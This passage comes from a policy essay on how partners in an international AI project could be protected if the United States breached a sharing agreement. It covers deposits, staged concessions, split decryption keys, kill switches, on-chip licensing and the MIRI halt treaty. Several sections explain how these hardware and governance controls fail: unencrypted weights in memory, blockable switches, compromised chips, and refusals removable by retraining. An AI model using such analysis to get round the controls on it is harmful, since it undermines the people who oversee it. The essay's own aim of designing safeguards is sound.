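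AI then raises the gain from a breach to $3 trillion. Breaking the promise now leaves the project $2.6 trillion better off, and deterring a breach would take a deposit of at least $3.75 trillion. If the gain started at $300 billion and doubled every year, it would pass $400 billion in about five months and $3 trillion in a little over three years.

The chance of forfeiture matters as much as the size of the deposit. If the project thought the custodian had only a 50% chance of acting, the project's expected loss would be $250 billion, and the deposit would not deter a breach even at the original gain of $300 billion.

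Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the American economy. Each addition would have to be made before the gain from a breach exceeded the existing deposit. Missing an addition should count as a breach, so that the partners are warned while the project still has something significant to lose. But a deposit large enough to deter a breach may be more than any legislature would approve.

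They also mention depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Americans would miss the original Declaration of Independence, but a government would probably not give up $3 trillion to get it back.

### Keeping chips abroad

Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to deposit something the owner can keep using. The United States could put many AI chips in a country where it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run models. It could leave them there indefinitely, so nobody would have to decide when to return them. If it broke the agreement, the host could seize or destroy them. The project would depend on remote access to chips in the host's territory, much as its partners depend on remote access to the project's AI.

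The power shift problem probably weakens a deposit of chips less than a deposit of cash, because computing power becomes more valuable as AI does. But the penalty for a breach depends on how much of the project's computing power is abroad. A project with a fifth of its chips abroad would lose only that fifth, and if it was doubling its total capacity every year, it could make up the loss in about four months. It would also have to keep sending new chips, because losing the old ones would matter less as they aged.

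If the chips' maker can disable them remotely, a host that seized them might not be able to use them, but the project would still lose them. A greater concern for the United States is that the host could threaten to seize the chips over an unrelated dispute. Spreading the chips among several countries would limit the damage any one host could do, but it would also make each seizure a smaller penalty.

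War could also destroy chips held abroad. The Intercept (2026) describes Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. By early August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), which also quotes an insurer's view that little can protect such buildings from bombs and drones. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the Amazon sites were still offline in September. If a third country destroyed the deposited chips, the United States would no longer have them to lose by breaking its promise.

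### Small, reversible steps

The partners can also protect themselves by giving up less at a time, beginning with small steps that either side can undo. For example, China could halt its AI programme without dismantling it, as suggested earlier.

Suppose a partner's concessions are worth $500 billion to the project. If the partner makes them all on the first day, the project can take the full $500 billion and deliver nothing. If the partner makes them in ten equal stages, and starts each stage only after receiving the benefits for the previous one, the project can cheat it out of only $50 billion and would lose the concessions still to come. This deterrent weakens as fewer concessions remain, and at the last stage the project has no further concessions to lose. An agreement with no fixed last stage would avoid creating a predictable moment to cheat.

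Stages also help when governments change. If an election falls between two steps, the partners can see how the new president behaves before taking the next step. Iran used a similar method in the opposite direction from 2019, when it began breaching the nuclear deal gradually, in ways it could undo.

A halted AI programme soon becomes harder to restart, because its engineers leave and its chips age. If China needed a year to restart, and the United States could gain a decisive lead within six months of breaking the agreement, China's right to restart would give it little protection. The agreement could require the United States to pay to keep the halted programme's staff together, but American politicians might find it hard to justify funding a Chinese AI programme.

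### Refusing to sell chipmaking equipment

Some partners have leverage without a deposit because the project needs what they make. MacAskill's note for Forethought lists threats other countries could make to persuade the United States to join an international AI project. Countries that supply chips or chipmaking machines could refuse to sell them, or sell them to China instead. Others could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI products.

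Other countries could use the same threats to punish a breach. MacAskill concedes many of the demands look unlikely today, but he argues that governments may behave very differently if they think superintelligence is close. He also thinks the threats need not be very credible if the demand is modest. A demand to resume benefits that the United States has already agreed to share seems modest.

But refusing to sell equipment works slowly, because the project would keep the chips it already had. If it had planned to double its computing power every year, a complete halt in supply would leave it with half the computing power it had planned after one year and a quarter after two. That would set the project back, but it might not need the extra chips if it was already far ahead. It could also stockpile chips before breaking the agreement, so suppliers that want to keep their leverage should deliver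 in small batches.

The suppliers would suffer too, because they would lose a very large customer and the United States could retaliate, for instance by withholding the American parts used in Dutch chipmaking machines. Taiwan relies on American help against China, so it would be reluctant to take part. The United States could also offer the Netherlands a separate settlement, as it did with its larger trading partners in the gambling dispute.

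### Sabotage and preventive attack

Powerful rivals might threaten to damage the project itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", which resembles nuclear deterrence. Each major power holds back from an AI project that would threaten the others because it expects them to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, and deny that they are recommending attacks.

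Such a threat needs clear limits that each side can monitor, as well as the ability and will to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists methods such as planting corrupt training data on the internet, interfering with chip production or a data centre's power supply, and bombing the data centre. It also gives reasons leaders might not use them. Governments may be too slow to prepare, and past sabotage has typically happened during wars.

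The attacks in the Gulf make physical strikes easier to imagine, and *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) reports others in Russia and Ukraine. But these attacks took place in wars that had already begun. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) notes that the sites Iran hit in the Emirates and Bahrain were not AI data centres, though a senior Iranian official has now threatened to attack AI data centres too if the United States restarts the war. Bombing an AI project on the territory of a nuclear power at peace would be a much larger step.

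In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that states would do this: many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But they add that a state might still risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

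Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more worried. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that a rival might try a limited cyberattack or conventional strike, thinking it could avoid a full war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Secrecy might not help, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the project's work may see force as its only option.

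Any such attack has to come before the lead is decisive, because afterwards the leader could prevent or defeat it. The rival must therefore decide early, when it has the least evidence about what the leader intends. A missed payment might result from a budget dispute, or it might be the first sign of a bid for dominance. The rival could lose its chance to act if it waits to find out, but attacking at once could start a nuclear war over a budget dispute.

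Sabotage would be far out of proportion to most breaches of a sharing agreement, and physical strikes would generally be illegal as well. Malawi could not credibly threaten sabotage anyway. The threat is most relevant to a rival that gave up its own AI programme and fears losing its independence because of the breach.

### When partial reassurance is enough

Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment between states can change the incentives when a state's survival is at stake. They would rather have the powers agree not to build superintelligence, and check that everyone complies. This would avoid having any project hold superintelligence on everyone else's behalf, but it would also mean giving up the benefits of superintelligence.

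Patell and Guest accept that reassurance would be very difficult if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them, but they think rivals will probably be much less certain. Such an advantage may be technically impossible, or the United States may fail to achieve it or choose not to exploit it. The advantage may also be temporary, in which case a commitment would have to last only until other countries caught up. Rendall and colleagues, for example, mention the view that spies would soon erode any lead.

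Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The combined risk is 18%. If the rival would go to war at any risk above 15%, the United States needs only to lower the third estimate from 60% to 50%. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it first, the third estimate would have to fall to 15%. Ordinary diplomacy and a few new laws might achieve the smaller change, but probably not the larger one.

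This argument is more encouraging about preventing war than about getting partners to sign a sharing agreement. In the same example, there is a 70% chance that the United States never gains a decisive advantage, in which case deposits and trade retaliation can still work as long as the deposit keeps pace with the gain from breach. But even if they prevented every breach in that case, the remaining 18% risk would exceed the 5% that the partner in the earlier calculation would accept.

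That partner could accept a higher risk if it gave up less. If it kept enough of its own AI programme that a betrayal would cost it $250 billion instead of $1 trillion, it could tolerate a risk of up to 20% and would sign. However, the project might offer less in return for this smaller concession.

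## Making a breach hard to carry out: shared control of AI systems

A deposit no longer deters the United States once a breach is worth more to it than the deposit. Its partners would be safer if the United States could not run the project's AI without them, however strong the country had become. Several draft treaties and chip designs would divide physical control among states for this purpose, but nobody has tried any of them on a frontier AI project.

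### A project with nine founders

The most concrete plan is MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, written for Forethought. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, giving the United States 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what values to train into it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

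The six-founder rule probably protects the other founders better than the two-thirds rule does. Companies can buy equity in the project but cannot vote. If they bought all of the 23% for sale, and only the remaining 77% counted, the American 52% would amount to 67.5% of the votes, enough for the United States to reach two-thirds by itself. MacAskill includes the six-founder rule in his summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty text.

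A government that has decided to break the agreement will ignore votes, so MacAskill adds physical restraints. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights, and six founding countries would have to cooperate to decrypt them. MacAskill wants the switches and the encryption in case the United States creates AGI and then takes full control of the data centres.

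### How the American share of Intelsat shrank

The original Intelsat built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States founded it in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States had a large enough technological lead to build a network alone, but it worked with other countries because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it used the network. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at the start and at least 50.5% however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the votes.

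The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the network, and phased out an American company's management of the system. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

The United States therefore shared control of an important technology despite its commanding lead, and later gave up more control as it had promised. But satellites did not offer anyone a decisive strategic advantage, and armed forces had their own systems. It also needed other countries' consent, because a satellite could not carry calls to France without a ground station there.

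MacAskill copies Intelsat's two-stage timetable, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI. By then the United States might need its partners far less than it did in 1973, and have less reason to accept a smaller share.

Intelsat also gave its members free access to all its technical information. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, its author suggested that an AGI project could share less, for example by giving members only encrypted pieces of the weights.

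### Splitting a key nine ways

MacAskill suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret number, called the key, and split the key into shares, one for each founder. Any six founders could combine their shares to recover the key, but five could learn nothing about it from theirs.

The method is easiest to understand when any two founders can recover the key. Suppose the key is 7. The project chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each founder a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). A founder who knows only the point (1, 10) can draw a line from it to any height on the axis, so the key could still be any number. Two founders can draw the only line that passes through both their points and read the key where it crosses the axis.

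To require six founders, the project replaces the line with a curve:

*y* = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *k* is the key and the project picks the other five numbers at random. Six points are enough to fix all six unknowns. With five points, there is still a curve for every possible key. (Real systems use whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that five shares give no hint of which keys are more likely.)

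Any four founders can therefore keep the weights locked by refusing to help. To unlock them, the United States would need five of the other eight. If Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed, it would need only one of Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Six of the other eight could also unlock the weights without the United States, which would help them after a breach.

### When soldiers enter the data centres

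Suppose the project in the running example had adopted MacAskill's design, and the American government then sent soldiers into the data centres on its own soil.

The soldiers could not read the weights in storage. But ordinary AI chips have to decrypt a model before they can run it, so the weights of any model in use would be unencrypted in the machines' memory. A government that controlled the building and had the engineers' help could probably copy them. It could do the same with a model still in training, which may well be the most advanced one. Splitting the key mainly protects models that nobody is using, which are unlikely to be the ones the United States wants most.

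To protect a model in use, a chip has to prevent whoever holds it from reading the secret data on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces rules about how the chip is used. This processor would encrypt weights before they left the device, so that only certain other devices could read them. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner or to a group of states.

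Existing chips offer much less protection. Nvidia's H100 has security features meant for cloud customers who share machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that these features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

The other founders could next try the kill switch. If the switch needs a signal to shut the machines down, the soldiers can block it by cutting the cable before they go in. A better switch would stop the machines when a signal fails to arrive. Each chip would need a new digital licence from the founders at regular intervals and would stop working when the licence ran out.

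Ansari describes one such design, by James Petrie, which places thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks the licence and controls a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million, only 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

The founders would have to choose how long each licence lasts. If it lasts 30 days, the United States can seize the machines just after a renewal and use them for nearly a month. If it lasts one day, a day's network failure could stop every machine in the project.

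Even a perfect switch would not be enough if it covered only the project's own machines, because the United States could copy the weights and run the model in ordinary American data centres. Under MacAskill's proposal, members promise not to train frontier models outside the project, but they can still own chips.

### Who dares to press the switch

The partners would also suffer from a shutdown, because the same machines serve their hospitals and ministries. If they shut down the American half of the project's machines, the half outside the United States might keep running, but the American president would also have access to the kill switches and could shut that half down in retaliation.

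The United States could exploit this by seizing the data centres, keeping every partner's service running, and promising to continue it for any founder that kept renewing the licences. Each government would then have to decide whether to switch off its own hospitals' AI over a breach that had not yet hurt it. Some would probably wait. In the gambling dispute, the larger trading partners similarly made their own deals.

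MacAskill leaves open how many founders it would take to trigger a shutdown. If any one founder can shut the project down, the United States will find it hard to prevent a justified shutdown, but a single founder can also cause an unjustified one. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 1% chance every year of shutting the project down because of a mistake, blackmail or a hacker. If these risks are independent, the chance of an unjustified shutdown is about 9% each year and 60% over ten years. If six founders have to agree, unjustified shutdowns become very unlikely, but the United States can block a justified one by winning over three of the other eight.

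MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. In a milder version he mentions, each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. If ownership followed equity, the other eight founders together could destroy 15% of the chips. The United States might agree to that because it would lose little.

Slowing chips by degrees could suit small breaches better than shutting them down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes controls of this kind, on the grounds that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same machines. If the project gave its partners an outdated model, the partners could slow its chips by a quarter until it supplied the right one. They would be more likely to carry out a threat to do this than a threat to shut everything down.

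### Keeping the service after a breach

Shutting down the American machines would hurt the United States without restoring anyone's service. To restore it, the partners would need a model they could open and machines to run it on.

MacAskill's design comes close to giving the other founders both the model and the machines to run it. If each kept a full encrypted copy of the weights, six of them could combine their shares of the decryption key and run the model on the machines outside the United States. This would work only if the United States could not switch those machines off, so its access would have to be limited to the switches for machines on its own territory. American negotiators would object that this restrains the United States more than anyone else. Their partners could reply that the United States already has most of the votes and half of the computing power.

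Countries outside the project would gain nothing from this arrangement. The draft gives Malawi the right to buy remote access, but no machines and no share of the key. If the founders fell out and shut down each other's data centres, Malawi would lose its service with no say in the dispute.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe a form of sharing that could help Malawi more, in which the project would put a copy of its model on sealed chips that the recipient keeps. The recipient could use the model privately but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the project could not take the copy back. This would offer much of the safety of remote access and the permanence of open weights.

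But the United States could still switch off the copy if it alone renewed the chips' licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest that changes to the chips' rules should need signatures from all or a large fraction of the states in the agreement.

A copy of a model also becomes outdated, and access to newer models is harder to guarantee. Aarne and Petrie consider chips that would not run a new model until its owner had shared it with other states. They think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model, and that states are more likely to treat sharing as an expectation, perhaps for a reasonable price. In that case, the partners would depend on an ordinary promise for access to newer models.

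Some proposals for controlling AI would leave small countries with fewer chips of their own. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and keep chips in a few large data centres, with remote access for everyone else. This would help governments find the chips if they later wanted to restrain AI development, but small buyers would depend on the states that host the data centres. A large shared data centre in Africa, run by the countries that use it, might be a reasonable compromise, since inspectors could track it and it would be outside both the United States and China.

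| Design | Effect if the United States seizes the data centres on its soil | Would the partners keep their AI? |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-thirds votes** | None | Not because of the votes |
| **Split key** | Protects models that nobody is using | Only if six other founders have encrypted copies and machines |
| **Kill switches** | Stop the project's machines, if they still work | No; using them may end the partners' own service |
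| **Half the computing power abroad** | Leaves the United States with half | Yes, if the partners can open the weights and the United States cannot switch the machines off |
| **Locked copies on recipients' chips** | None | Yes, but the model will age |

### How soon the chips could be ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use. Governments can already inspect data centres, restrict chip exports and make cloud companies cut off customers. Checking a chip's location still needs engineering work. Trusted servers would time the chip's reply, and since signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply would show that the chip is nearby.

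The mechanisms partners would need after a seizure are less advanced. Ansari thinks off-switches inside chips and remote disablement still require research. A system that starts a training run only when several governments have signed gets the lowest rating, "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* likewise reported in July that enforcement mechanisms are still mostly policy proposals, not designs engineers could build.

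Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip companies began today, the controls would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A project that created AGI before then would need cruder restraints, such as foreign staff who can cut a data centre's power. The host government could remove the staff and reconnect the power within days.

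A government could also attack the chips it holds. Ansari thinks opening and altering thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical even for a state. Ansari worries more about a secret weakness introduced during design or manufacture. This is an awkward problem for the partners because Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification. Each device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could use a hidden weakness in its own processor. They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examine one device in every 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. But a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a model, and inspection at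 this rate would miss it 99.9% of the time.

Ansari argues that chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. This is sensible while other states can still punish a violator, but evidence would be of little use against a violator with a decisive strategic advantage.

Under Aarne and Petrie's scheme, a state needs the other states' signatures to change the rules on its chips, so it cannot change them suddenly. But if one state secretly found a flaw that freed its own chips from the rules, it might be able to block the repair by refusing to sign it, while the states that followed the rules would still be bound by them.

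### AI that cannot be used for conquest

A partner might accept American control of the AI if it knew that the United States could not use the AI to attack. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample its rivals, even with powerful AI.

One kind of guarantee limits the AI itself. Developers could remove dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or train the AI not to use them for anyone, including the American government. Patell and Guest suggest starting by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model spec, the document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. But nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.

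Other countries would have to verify that the AI systems they know about have these limits, and that the United States has no secret systems without them. To check for secret systems, they might have to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States.

Even limits set in good faith could fail over time. An AI that refuses to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people use for weapons. It might also help build a successor without those limits. Patell and Guest consider AI that would help build only successors with the same limits, but they warn that this could make later mistakes very hard to correct.

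The sealed chips described above could enforce some limits in hardware, but only if partners could confirm that every powerful chip had the device and the device could recognise forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie admit that recognising such work is difficult, because harm often depends on how people use a result rather than on the calculation that produced it.

Restrictions could also apply to weapons instead of AI. An active shield is a weapon that cannot fire unless someone has attacked its owner. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself when it enters another country's airspace. Locks on nuclear weapons show that states will accept some technical restraints, but those locks prevent unauthorised individuals from using the weapons, not the government that owns them.

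For active shields to reassure other countries, the locks would have to be genuine and cover most of the American arsenal. The United States would also have to show that it was not building unlocked replacements and that it could not unlock the weapons by faking an attack. It would worry, in turn, that an enemy could keep the weapons from detecting a real attack. A lock that depends only on a missile's location would be easier to verify than one that depends on who started a war.

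Under automatic degradation, a system that detected an American first strike would lock or destroy important American assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres. Patell and Guest compare it to the snapback procedure in the Iran nuclear deal. The system would have to distinguish a real strike from a forged one. If the United States could override the penalty after a false alarm, it might also do so after a real attack.

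These guarantees would protect the partners' independence more than their share of the benefits. Even if an AI refused to help invade Canada, an official could still cut off Canada's access to it.

Automatic degradation would be the easiest of these ideas to adapt to benefit sharing. A neutral meter could measure the service each partner received, and the project's chips could slow down whenever the readings fell below the agreed level. Its readings would be easier to verify than a report of a first strike. Someone other than the partners would have to control the readings, since the partners could fake a shortfall to extract concessions. The chips would also need the kind of enforcement hardware that Ansari says still requires research.

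### Halting development instead of sharing control

All these designs are meant to restrain whoever owns extremely powerful AI, on the assumption that somebody will build it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic and would rather stop anyone from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) presents a draft treaty written for MIRI.

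The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. MacAskill would require permission for runs above a threshold a thousand times higher. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the draft's limit. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

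The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for ten years, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would now take about 59,000 times as much computing.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it would act by unanimous consensus. It seems either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can use its veto.

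The enforcement terms partly make up for this. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. If there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the draft's rules, a member can also act without the council's approval. It should normally try sanctions and other peaceful measures first. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members agree not to retaliate if the action was measured, and the council reviews it afterwards.

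Leaving would also be hard. A state must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that time it must hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. These rules bind the strongest states, whereas most proposed AI treaties penalize recipients.

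The draft reduces the power shift problem but does not remove it. No member should be much stronger at the time of a breach than when it signed. But the chips remain in the countries that own them, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state might be able to break out quickly. Other countries would have to notice and respond before it succeeded, and if the violator were the United States or China, they would also have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power.

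Smaller members would still depend on others for some benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure to encourage them to join, but the draft sets out no specific remedy if that access stops. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve a medium-sized training run, so either country could prevent Malawi from training a useful model of its own. Malawi could complain only to the council that those two countries run.

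The biggest drawback of a halt is that everyone would have to wait for the benefits of more capable general AI, or never get them. Those benefits might include a cure for a disease or economic growth in a poor country. People could keep using existing models, and the draft allows specialised AI for purposes such as driving and medical diagnosis. But the halt might last for decades, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up useful abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

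Whether a long delay is justified depends mostly on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. At that level of risk, a long delay looks easy to justify. If the chance were one in 100,000, a halt lasting decades would probably do more harm than good, and sharing control of the AI would look much better.
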